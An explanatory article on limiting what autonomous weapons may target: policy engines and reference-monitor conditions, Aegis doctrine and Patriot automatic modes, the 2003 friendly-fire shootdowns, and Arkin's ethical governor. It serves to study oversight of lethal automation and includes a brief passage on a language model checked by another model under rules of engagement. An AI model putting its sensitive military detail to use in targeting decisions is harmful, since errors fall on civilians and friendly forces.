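# Machine-enforced limits on what autonomous weapons may target

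## What it means for a machine to limit a weapon's choice of targets

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US military's definition is almost the same. Read broadly, it covers old and new weapons, from naval mines to shipboard guns that can shoot down incoming missiles on their own. A person still decides to activate the weapon, under rules of engagement, which are a military's orders on when, where and against whom its members may use force. Within those orders, a commander gives the weapon its target-selection authority, which is permission to choose its own targets within set limits. Several designs, which borrow heavily from computer security, try to enforce those limits by machine during the mission, when nobody is reviewing each attack.

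### How sensor data becomes an attack

An autonomous weapon works from a description of its target, whereas an artillery crew fires at a place and time where it has judged the target to be. The weapon's sensors produce data about the surroundings, software compares the data with a stored pattern called the target profile, and a match triggers the attack. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, set out this sequence in *Target profiles* (2019). The profile is the set of sensor characteristics that the weapon treats as indicating a target.

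The profile of an anti-personnel mine can be as crude as a weight of more than 10 kilograms on a pressure plate, and for an anti-vehicle mine the threshold might be 150 kilograms. Other weapons detect the heat of an engine, the sound of a particular ship or the signature of a radar, and newer ones carry image-recognition software trained on thousands of pictures. Every profile only approximates what the designer had in mind. The designer of the anti-personnel mine meant it for enemy soldiers, but a civilian or a cow also weighs more than 10 kilograms. Moyes concludes that a commander has to know everything that falls within the profile, including the things nobody wants to hit. Machine learning makes this harder, because the features that trigger a false match may be nothing like those a person would notice.

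By the time the weapon is activated, the commander may have set the type of target, the area and the length of the mission. But the commander does not know the specific target, or the time and place at which the weapon will apply force, according to *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020).

A strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 illustrates the division. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, relied on Ukrainian officers and on specialists who examined the wreckage. They said Russian operators programmed a small drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Once it was close, its software picked the object to strike, most likely propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. The drone had no radio link to its operators. It missed and exploded against the wall of an apartment building,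 killing three people (Hindustan Times, *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, 2026). Drones in that war more often use what soldiers call last-mile autonomy, in which a pilot chooses the target and software steers only the final seconds.

### Three places to put a rule

Suppose a commander wants no attack within 500 metres of a hospital. If the rule is only a written order, the staff plan the mission around it, but nothing in the weapon enforces it after launch.

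Alternatively, programmers can write the rule into the targeting software, so that the program that finds targets also discards those too close to the hospital. Weapons in service already choose targets within settings of this general kind. *Stop Saying "AI"*, a 2026 paper, gives the example of a long-range anti-ship missile that picks a specific vessel out of a group, within parameters that designers or operators fixed beforehand. But because a built-in rule is part of a large program, a bug or an update anywhere in that program may disable it, and a tester has to understand the whole program to be sure that the rule holds.

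The remaining option is a policy engine, a component separate from the software that proposes attacks. It tests each proposal against stated rules and allows or refuses it. The targeting software can then be as complicated as its makers like, because it can only propose attacks and cannot fire.

A separate checker is not necessarily reliable, however. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) describes a research prototype in which a language model directs sensors and vehicles at a military checkpoint under numbered rules of engagement. Under one rule, operator instructions cannot override the others. A component named JudgeLLM checks the model's decisions against the rules. If JudgeLLM is itself a language model, as its name indicates, then nobody can fully test either the model making the decisions or the one checking them.

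A policy engine also differs from a runtime monitor, a simple, verified component that watches complex software as it runs and takes over when a limit is about to be crossed. A monitor might turn an aircraft back before it leaves its permitted area. The policy engine instead waits for a request and answers it.

### The parts of the engine and the conditions it must meet

The design comes from the protection of computer networks. In *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), NIST, the US standards institute, divides the job between a policy decision point, which decides whether to grant a request, and a policy enforcement point, which allows or blocks the connection. NIST uses "policy engine" for only part of the deciding side. For a weapon it makes more sense to apply the term to both points, because a refusal protects people only if it can stop the missile. The enforcement point here would be physical,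 such as a switch in the firing circuit that stays open until the decision point sends a permit.

What such a guard has to be like is a much older question. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on computers that people with different security clearances would share. His panel assumed a malicious user who could write programs of his own. It proposed a "reference monitor", a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs with a list of what that user may do. The mechanism had to meet three conditions:

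- **Nothing it guards can tamper with it.** If a program can alter the guard, the guard's approval is worthless. In a weapon, neither the targeting software nor an update to it may be able to rewrite the rules.
- **Every request passes through it.** If some program may skip the check, that program has become part of the guard and must meet the same standards. In a weapon, no second path may lead to the firing circuit.
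- **It is small enough to analyse and test completely.** Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

Anderson showed how a real system, a Honeywell computer of the time, failed. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write files, the program called on the operating system, most of which ran with that check suspended, so requests could get around the guard. Even if the operating system is counted as the guard, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had repeatedly broken into it. A later US catalogue of security controls, which CSF Tools' *AC-25* reproduces, repeats the three conditions nearly word for word.

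They suit weapons because engineers can hope to prove that a program comparing a handful of values with a short list meets its specification, whereas nobody can test an image-recognition network on every scene it might encounter. Anderson also warned against adding security to a finished system, which counts against adding an engine to an existing weapon whose firing circuit can already be reached by several routes.

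### What the rules can express

Default deny is the rule that anything not expressly permitted is refused. An engine built on this rule needs no list of things the weapon must spare, because it blocks an attack on any object that matches no permission. The rule can also cover breakdowns, so that if the engine crashes, the switch stays open and the weapon cannot fire. That is clearly the safer way to fail for a weapon that hunts vehicles, but it may be fatal for a ship relying on the weapon to stop incoming missiles.

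A hard exclusion is a ban on a target type or area that neither the weapon's software nor its operator can lift during the mission. Excluded areas are easier to enforce than excluded types because the machine needs only a map and a position, not the ability to recognise a type of target. Article 36 is wary of weapons that hold fire when they detect, say, an ambulance. Many kinds of vehicle serve as ambulances, and their markings are not always visible. The law also presumes that things are civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary, while a list of protected objects puts the burden on civilians to resemble an entry on it. Moyes also fears that commanders would come to trust the feature and use the weapon in places where they otherwise wouldn't. He is less concerned about a ship's missile defence that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire, because the setting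 is controlled and there are few ways an aircraft can appear.

Class-specific authorisation means granting permission to attack separately for each class of target, often at different levels of command. A battalion commander might be able to authorise attacks on radars, while only a general could authorise attacks on bridges. Some designs require several consents, as in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), where a class of engagement can require an "allow" from each of several officers' separate checks.

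An override is a human decision to set aside the engine's result. Overrides that stop an approved attack are easy to accept, but one that forces through a refused attack can bypass any limit the engine enforces, so a designer has to decide which refusals can be overridden. *Policy Cards* (2025), a scheme for writing rules that software can read, includes an example for a military planning assistant. The example's rules forbid the assistant to use force on its own, require escalation whenever it would designate a target, and require overrides to be logged in a form that nobody can change afterwards.

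### One request, step by step

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft with four missiles is searching for air-defence radars. The engine that enforces its targeting limits holds one hard exclusion, a circle of 500 metres around a hospital that lies 6 kilometres east and 4 kilometres north of a reference point. A brigade commander has signed an authorisation that covers only radars, in a rectangle extending 20 kilometres east and 10 kilometres north from the same point, from 14:00 to 16:00, at a confidence of at least 0.90. The commander's secret key produces a digital signature that the engine can verify. Changing a single character of the authorisation makes the verification fail.

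The targeting software now proposes an attack on a target it classifies as an air-defence radar, with a confidence of 0.94. The proposal lists the position as 12.4 kilometres east and 7.9 kilometres north and the time as 14:32, and the signed authorisation is attached. The engine runs six checks. Each fails if one particular detail is changed, in which case the engine refuses the attack.

| Check, in order | A proposal that fails it | Reason logged |
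|---|---|---|
| The signature is valid and its owner may authorise this mission | Someone has altered the end time since signing | Invalid authorisation |
| No hard exclusion applies | Position 6.3 km east, 4.0 north, which is 300 m from the hospital | Excluded area |
| The authorisation names this class | Class: bridge | Class not authorised |
| The position lies inside the permitted area | Position 12.4 km east, 10.6 north | Outside area |
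| The time lies inside the permitted period | Time: 16:03 | Authorisation expired |
| The confidence reaches the minimum | Confidence: 0.81 | Confidence too low |

The original proposal passes all six checks, so the enforcement point closes the circuit for one missile for a few seconds. Another attack needs a new request. Any single failure is enough to refuse a request, so the order of the checks does not affect the verdict. If the engine stops at the first failure, however, the order determines which reason it logs. An engine that always runs all six checks can log every failure.

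All of this is ordinary in office computing. NIST's *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations* describes access control that checks the attributes of the requester and the object, along with conditions such as time and location, against a policy and refuses any request that does not satisfy it. The guide also allows the decision to depend on a measure of confidence in an attribute.

For each request, the engine logs the proposed values, the version of the rules, the result of the checks, the verdict and the signer. To be useful in an investigation, this record has to be tamper-evident, meaning that later alteration or deletion can be detected. A common method is to store in each entry a short digest calculated from the previous entry, so that an altered entry no longer matches the digest in the next one. Deleting the most recent entries would not create a mismatch, so someone also has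 to keep a copy of the latest digest elsewhere.

### What the engine cannot check

In the example, the engine can verify the signature and read the time from its own clock, but it relies on other equipment for the class, the confidence and the position. If the targeting software labels a bus as a radar with a confidence of 0.97, the bus passes every check. If jamming shifts the navigation by half a kilometre, a target beside the hospital may appear to lie outside the circle. A wider margin around the hospital helps with the position error but not with the wrong label.

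The minimum confidence is weaker protection than it looks. Even if the scores are accurate, so that 94 of every 100 objects scored at 0.94 are radars, four attacks at that score carry about a 22 per cent chance of at least one mistake (1 − 0.94⁴, if the errors are independent). Scores that were accurate on a test range may also not be accurate in fog or against decoys. A cap on the number of attacks under one authorisation would limit the damage from such mistakes.

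A correct label can still lead to a terrible attack. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on autonomous weapons, made this point in a 2026 interview with Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. A radar-seeking missile switches on its seeker in flight and destroys the radar it finds, even if that radar is on top of a school or hospital. An engine would catch this only if somebody had put the school or hospital on its map.

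The Zaporizhzhia strike exposes two further gaps. First, an engine that applies its rules perfectly will still approve an attack on propane tanks at a petrol station if the people who write the rules list them as a permitted class. Second, the drone hit something other than what its software had apparently chosen, and a check at release cannot control where a weapon lands once it is on its way. NIST describes a similar limit in computer networks, where an enforcement point cannot apply further policy to traffic that has passed it.

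### The law, and four questions

International humanitarian law is the law of armed conflict. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) sets out the duties that matter most here. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians and civilian objects from combatants and military objectives, and to direct attacks only against the latter. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions require those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and minimize civilian harm, and to cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful.

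Of these duties, a policy engine helps more with distinction than with proportionality. Rules about classes of target can implement part of distinction, at least for objects such as air-defence radars, whose military character is fairly stable. They work less well for trucks or bridges, which may be civilian one day and military the next. States also disagree about whether a whole class of targets is specific enough for the law. Proportionality is harder because the example's proposal doesn't include the number of civilians nearby or the military value of destroying the radar. The commander therefore has to make that judgement beforehand, through the choice of class, area and hours, and it becomes outdated as the mission goes on. Bruun and colleagues found wide agreement that people may rely on autonomous functions for part of this work and that people remain accountable, but the limits of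 that reliance are still contested.

Much therefore depends on what people put into the engine and who those people are. Four questions help compare arrangements as different as a naval air defence and a draft treaty. What does the arrangement restrict, such as types of target, areas, hours or the number of attacks? Does an order, the targeting software or a separate guard enforce the restriction? Who may grant or change permission? What does the arrangement record?

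## Patriot and Aegis: automatic fire allowed by class of target

Armed forces have let machines choose targets in missile defence for decades, because a crew may have only a minute or less to respond. Aegis is the US Navy's system for defending ships, and Patriot is the US Army's mobile air and missile defence. On both, a crew can authorise automatic fire by class of target, for example permitting it against incoming missiles while deciding for itself whether to fire at aircraft. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, classes both as human-supervised autonomous weapons, meaning that once activated they can select and attack targets alone, but an operator can stop them.

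### Doctrine statements on Aegis

The main Aegis radar can follow more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), and a computer element called "command and decision" is the core of the system. For each object, the computer keeps a track, a running file of its position, height, speed and course, and its identity if a person or machine has established it.

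A doctrine statement is a rule, stored in advance, that fixes how the computer reacts to any track meeting certain conditions. The conditions concern speed, altitude, bearing from the ship, range and identity. The Navy keeps the real values secret, but an invented statement might order automatic engagement of any track that

- nobody has identified as friendly,
- lies within 15 nautical miles, on a bearing between 030 and 120 degrees,
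- flies below 300 feet, and
- approaches at more than 500 knots.

A helicopter on the same bearing is too slow to match the first statement, and a fast jet at 5,000 feet is too high, so the crew has to deal with both. A second statement could cover those tracks but require an operator's approval before firing.

The ship's commanding officer approves the doctrine statements, and the watch team activates them in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights the ship. The U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for ships' technical manuals, does not name Aegis but describes this function as people entering doctrine by hand to select and adjust the combat system's automatic reactions to threats.

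This arrangement lets the captain make the judgement before the attack, with time to consider where friendly aircraft will be flying, and have a statement switched off when they return. The system does not fire automatically on a track that matches no active statement, which amounts to default deny. But of the five conditions, only identity concerns who the object belongs to. The other four describe how it moves, and a friendly jet can move much like a missile.

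### How Patriot decides what it is looking at

Patriot's software classifies each track as an aircraft, a ballistic missile, or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. It also identifies whose side the object is on. The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) lists the possible identities as friend, true friend, assumed friend, special friend, unknown and hostile, and the system can assign them automatically or leave this to the operators.

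Much of the identification depends on identification friend or foe (IFF). The battery sends a radio challenge, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft replies with the right code. In 2003 all coalition aircraft used Mode 1, a simple unencrypted code, while Mode 4 was encrypted. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, since the transponder may be broken.

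The operators also choose how the battery fires, following their unit's standing procedures. In semi-automatic mode they select each target and order each engagement. In automatic mode the system does both, and the operators watch and can intervene. By 2003 the system had an automatic mode specifically for tactical ballistic missiles, the short-range kind that Iraq was firing.

John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes the origin of its automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017). A contractor's engineer told him that the firing logic had been adapted from Safeguard, a system built to intercept Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's computer could run the battle because there was little risk of mistaken identity at that altitude. Patriot works lower down, in crowded air, so the Army's first guidance was not to use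 the automatic mode at all. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot had to stop Iraqi Scud missiles that flew too fast for people to handle each step. By Hawley's account, the Army trusted the mode far too much after the war.

Patriot can also hold fire based on where it predicts a missile will land. It did not fire at six Iraqi missiles for this reason during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US spokeswoman told Arms Control Today (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*).

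Protected corridors, by contrast, are meant to spare the aircraft inside them. A corridor is a stretch of airspace through which friendly aircraft fly at agreed heights and speeds, so air defenders can treat keeping to it as a sign that an aircraft is friendly. It does not strictly rule out fire, because there is no reason to spare something identified as a missile diving at the battery just because it is in a corridor. Coalition pilots over Iraq followed a network of "airborne highways", as UPI (2003) reported, but its purpose was to prevent collisions among more than 1,000 aircraft a day. Such routes protect aircraft from missiles only if the planners know where the batteries are.

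### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq began its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The crew of a US Patriot battery, watching for ballistic missiles, saw the aircraft displayed on their screen as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) challenge, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen.

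The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the crew had about one minute to decide and had followed the rules of engagement, which let them fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. The error began with the target profile, whose criteria were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was likely to fire.

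IFF failed on both the Tornado and the battery. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit instruments did not show. Ground crew had checked Mode 4 before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the transponder answered any challenge during the mission. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The battery's main communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, and they lacked a wider picture of the surrounding air traffic.

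The software counted the missing reply among the signs of a hostile missile, and the crew then took the missing reply as a reason to believe the software. The two checks were not independent, because both relied on the same broken transponder. The board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch.

If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The pilot had kept to the published height and speed for returning aircraft. The board noted that he might have flown a different route if the planners had allowed for the Patriot positions. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators reached a similar view of the crew's conduct,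 blaming the transponder and finding no negligence.

People launched this missile, so this was not automatic fire in the strict sense. But they had a minute to decide and no independent information to check the symbol they saw. Hawley concludes more generally that an automated system run by a badly trained crew is fully automatic in practice.

### The Hornet

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before a battery fired. According to Hawley, they kept batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

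On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18 Hornets were flying back to their carrier from central Iraq. A US Central Command investigation found that a Patriot battery mistook one of them for an Iraqi missile and notified the batteries' command centre, which marked the jet's path as a missile track (*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, The Washington Post, 2004). Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that it was the target. Each report made the others more convincing. The centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

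Hawley's version differs on two points. He attributes the false ballistic missile track to electromagnetic interference between radars. He also says the tactical director, the officer in charge at the command centre, ordered the launchers brought to ready but did not mean to order a launch. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the director either did not know or had forgotten, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor flew to the predicted point, switched on its own seeker, found no missile there and homed in on the Hornet.

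If Hawley is right, the standby arrangement was a kind of enforcement point, because it kept the system from firing. But unlike the policy engine in the earlier example, it did not tie each permit to one request. Ending standby let the system fire at whatever the software had already decided to attack. So, at least while a target was waiting, the crew could not prepare for a shot without also authorising one.

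The agreement between the batteries also deserves suspicion, because two batteries of the same type, with the same kind of radar and similar software, may well make the same mistake. A command centre that receives its picture from them adds little confirmation. The same objection applies to any scheme that requires several officers to consent if they are all looking at one machine's output.

The two accounts also leave it uncertain who authorised the shot. The 1987 manual lists recording the results of each engagement among a Patriot battery's functions, and a later chapter, the U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, mentions a built-in data recorder. Neither describes a separate entry for what a commander meant to permit. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director, whereas a Central Command spokeswoman told the Post that no disciplinary action was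 warranted.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and judged its missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas it was assigned to defend, and none did damage. The board said it often had too little data to establish the exact causes of the shootdowns, but it identified three shortfalls. First, Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as in many exercises, and the board was puzzled by the lack of resolve to fix it. Second, the air defence systems shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". Third, the operating method was largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack but not the war in Iraq.

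Iraq was a poor match for Patriot because friendly flights far outnumbered hostile missiles. In 30 days Patriot faced nine hostile missiles and some 41,000 friendly flights, a ratio the board rounded to 4,000 to 1. When the permitted class is that rare, even an excellent classifier can identify more false targets than real ones.

Let *F* be the number of friendly flights and *p* the chance that the software wrongly places a flight in the permitted class. Let *H* be the number of hostile missiles and *d* the chance that it recognises one. If the weapon fires at everything placed in the class, the share of engagements that are mistakes is

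*Fp* / (*Fp* + *Hd*).

With *F* = 41,000, *H* = 9 and perfect recognition of real missiles (*d* = 1), the results are as follows.

| Friendly flights misclassified | False targets expected | Share of engagements that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.41 | 4% |

Under these conditions, even if a classifier correctly identified 99.9 per cent of friendly flights, more than four in five of its engagements would be against friendly aircraft. Mistaken engagements would outnumber correct ones if the error rate for friendly flights exceeded 9 in 41,000, or about 1 in 4,600.

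The actual results were better than those in most rows of the table. Patriot wrongly fired on two aircraft, or one for every 20,500 flights. These mistakes made up 2 of its 11 engagements, or 18 per cent. Both rates are imperfect measures of the software, because many flights never came near a battery, operators may have stopped other false engagements, and in Hawley's account the Hornet's track was a phantom rather than a misread aircraft. Arms Control Today also reported that Patriot targeted a third coalition aircraft without shooting it down.

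The classifier must be more accurate than an error rate per flight suggests, because several batteries may each observe the same flight many times. With about 60 batteries deployed, the Defense Science Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. If flights averaged 50 observations each, there would be about two million, and an error rate of one in a million would still produce two false targets. No realistic test programme could easily confirm a rate that low, especially for combinations of faults that nobody had thought to test.

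If the same classifier, with an error rate of 1 in 1,000, faced 900 hostile missiles instead of nine, there would still be 41 false targets. They would make up only about 4 per cent of engagements, even though the software and the permission were unchanged. A commander who authorises automatic fire against a class therefore needs an estimate of how common that class will be, and should reconsider the authorisation when the estimate changes.

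Tightening the target profile lowers *p* but may also lower *d*. If tighter criteria cut the error rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 but missed one missile in nine, the expected false targets would fall from 41 to about 4, and one missile would get through. Commanders in 2003 feared chemical warheads, so that would have been a hard choice. The British board's proposal was more attractive because it might have avoided much of this trade-off. Leaving out missiles that Iraq was unlikely to have would narrow the profile without weakening the defence against those it did have.

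### Why the permission could not correct the label

Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war. It was permitted to target only ballistic missiles and, in self-defence, anti-radiation missiles. In a narrow sense the restriction held in both shootdowns, since the Tornado's track was labelled as an anti-radiation missile and the Hornet's as a ballistic missile. The restriction was also useful, because it excluded coalition aircraft whose tracks were labelled correctly and still let the crews respond to real missiles in time.

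But a rule about classes depends on the label being correct, as with the bus labelled as a radar in the earlier example, and even a faultless policy engine would have approved both tracks on the class rule. Catching the error requires evidence that the classifier did not use. For the Tornado, that might have been a flight plan, a working link to headquarters, or another half minute of radar data. Each of these takes time or equipment, and a crew that believes a missile is heading for it has little time.

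This also explains why the changes that followed were only partly about software. After Patriot shot down the Hornet, the Air Force, which controls Patriot's operations, required batteries to get specific approval for each engagement, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this in effect removed Patriot from the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive before a battery could get approval. He considers it lucky that Iraq fired no more of them. He wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

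The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) listed technical changes: satellite radio to connect the battalion command post with the headquarters that identifies tracks and authorises fire, and software to classify objects better and match tracks from different sensors. In Britain, the commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every way the transponder can fail. The Defense Science Board called for safe return corridors and more operator control, which would require new displays and training.

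How much more operator control can achieve is disputed. Hawley reports that trainees now learn to question the system's classifications, but he thinks it is almost unreasonable to expect people to supervise such a system reliably, because they are bad at watching a screen for hours and then taking over within a minute. Training had not become much longer, crews still moved on before they were truly proficient, and tests of new software still turned up errors like those of 2003. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) places the responsibility with designers and buyers, on the grounds that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service.

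People also make such errors without an automatic mode. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. CNAS blames overloaded commanders and suggests that better automation might have prevented it. That is plausible when people have more information than they can combine. Better automation of that kind would not have helped the Tornado, because the software had already combined the information and misidentified the aircraft.

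### In use today

Both systems remain in heavy use. US and Qatari Patriot batteries defeated an Iranian ballistic missile attack on Al Udeid air base in June 2025, with no American or Qatari casualties, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. and Qatari Forces Successfully Defend Against Iranian Ballistic Missile Attack* (2025). Arms Control Wonk's *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain* examined video of a US-operated launcher firing in Bahrain and images of damage to a residential neighbourhood. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists Patriot and Aegis among the weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves under defined conditions.

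Few people in the US military object to letting Patriot and Aegis fire automatically. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), published by the Army War College, treats protection against incoming missiles as a generally accepted necessity and as teamwork between people and machines. US policy exempts many such defences from the senior review it requires of other autonomous weapons.

The identification problem persists. On 22 December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two US Navy jets returning from operations over Yemen for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired on them. It destroyed one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other, as Task & Purpose reported. Investigators found that the ship's IFF had malfunctioned, a helicopter landing had reduced its radar coverage, and the radar on an accompanying surveillance aircraft had broken down. The watch was changing over,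 and The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) quotes the finding that members of the team did not understand when the strike aircraft would leave and return.

An automatic doctrine statement would have had to rely on the same faulty identification. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the first sign of trouble to reach the carrier group's staff was a friendly marking on a track previously labeled as a hostile cruise missile. Someone then asked the ship over the radio to stop shooting.

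## Arkin's ethical governor: a software layer that can veto fire

Patriot and Aegis apply a commander's permission inside the same combat system that identifies the target. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, proposed putting a separate component between an armed robot's controlling software and its weapons. This "ethical governor", an early policy engine for weapons, checks each attack the robot is about to make against rules drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and blocks any that fail. Arkin's team described a prototype in 2009 and tested it in simulation.

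Arkin took the idea to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years, according to the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. He spent the first year on a survey of soldiers, roboticists and policymakers, the second on the design and the third on the prototype. He pursued the idea because soldiers under stress kill civilians out of fear, anger or error. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire while unsure of a target. In *Counterpoint*, Arkin (2015) wrote that he did not expect any machine to behave perfectly in battle, but that machines could eventually do better than soldiers.

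### What a constraint contains

The rules in the prototype are called constraints. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, store each one as a short record that software can test and people can read. This one protects cultural property:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Active | Yes |
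| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | Bans attacks on cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
| Logical form | The target is discriminated AND the target is close to a cultural landmark |

"Discriminated" means the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. The general design also gives each constraint a category, such as proportionality or military necessity, so that the software can apply the constraints in order.

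Only the type, the active flag and the logical form affect the verdict. The descriptions let an operator read why the governor vetoed fire. The active flag is important because switching it off disables a rule without changing its text. The designers meant it for selecting the rules that suit a mission and for marking operator overrides.

Constraints from the law of war rarely change, so they go into a long-term store. Altering them requires "two-key" permission. Each mission's rules of engagement go into a short-term store.

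A prohibition describes an attack that the robot must not make, and can come from either the law or the rules of engagement. An obligation, such as the prototype's "Enemy convoys must be engaged", describes a target that the robot must attack, and comes only from the rules of engagement. The governor blocks any attack that no obligation covers, even if the attack breaks no prohibition.

This amounts to default deny, with obligations authorising attacks on specific classes of target. The word "obligation" is a little misleading, because the governor can only pass or block what the controlling software proposes and cannot start an attack. Arkin wanted every attack to rest on an explicit instruction that some person had accepted, so a commander who only wants to allow attacks on trucks has to write an order to attack them.

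### The test for permission to fire

The test runs only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists and a person has assumed responsibility. It has four steps:

1. The robot's perception software labels the target, for example as a combatant, and attaches a certainty λ. This must reach a threshold τ, which people set for each class before the mission.
2. Every active prohibition must be false for this attack.
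3. At least one active obligation must be true.
4. A search must find a weapon and a release position that keep the expected civilian harm within a limit.

If *F*₁ to *F*ₘ are the active prohibitions, *O*₁ to *O*ₙ the active obligations, and *C* means that the search succeeded, the robot may fire only if

(λ ≥ τ) and not (*F*₁ or … or *F*ₘ) and (*O*₁ or … or *O*ₙ) and *C*.

A component called the evidence generator turns sensor readings, map data and mission information into the true-or-false statements this test needs, such as "target within kill zone" (an area where the mission allows attacks). An interpreter then evaluates the constraints. If the proposed attack fails the test, the interpreter signals the "lethality permitter", which is the enforcement point in this design. The robot's planning software receives the reason, so the robot or its commander can make a new plan. The governor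 repeats the calculation each time the controlling software proposes an action.

If nobody has loaded an obligation, step 3 fails and the robot cannot fire, but if nobody has loaded a prohibition, step 2 passes automatically. Missing evidence probably has the same effects. If the map omits a cemetery, for example, the system has no statement that the target is close to a cultural landmark, so the prohibition has no effect. A more cautious rule would require positive evidence, such as a survey of the area for protected sites done within the past week.

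The test also covers people who surrender or are wounded. If the robot had already identified them as targets, it must not fire and should notify friendly forces to take them prisoner.

### Choosing the weapon

The search in step 4 begins with a number from 1 to 5 for the military necessity of the target. A table converts the number into a limit on collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. The designers invented the values for the demonstration:

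| Military necessity | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

The software starts with the most effective weapon on board. It checks the release positions from which that weapon would destroy the target, discards those that would violate a prohibition, and keeps the one with the least expected harm. If that harm still exceeds the limit, the software moves to a less effective weapon and searches again. If no weapons remain, it blocks the attack.

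In the 2009 listing of the main test, the attack follows this search even if the search fails, although the accompanying text says that a failed search blocks fire. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012) added the missing branch in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, so that the robot does not engage if it cannot achieve proportionality.

The procedure minimises harm for one weapon at a time and stops at the first weapon that meets the limit. It therefore never tests a less harmful weapon further down the list, as one of the demonstrations shows.

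### A funeral and a convoy

Both main demonstrations took place in MissionLab, Georgia Tech's simulator for robot missions. A simulated drone followed a fixed route through two kill zones with orders to attack groups of soldiers, small convoys and tanks. Its control software proposed an attack on every enemy it identified, so only the governor could stop an attack. Military necessity was set at 2.

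In the first case, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the prohibition applied and the governor blocked the attack. The designers based the case loosely on a 2006 news report that the US military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral, so the governor reached the same decision as the military.

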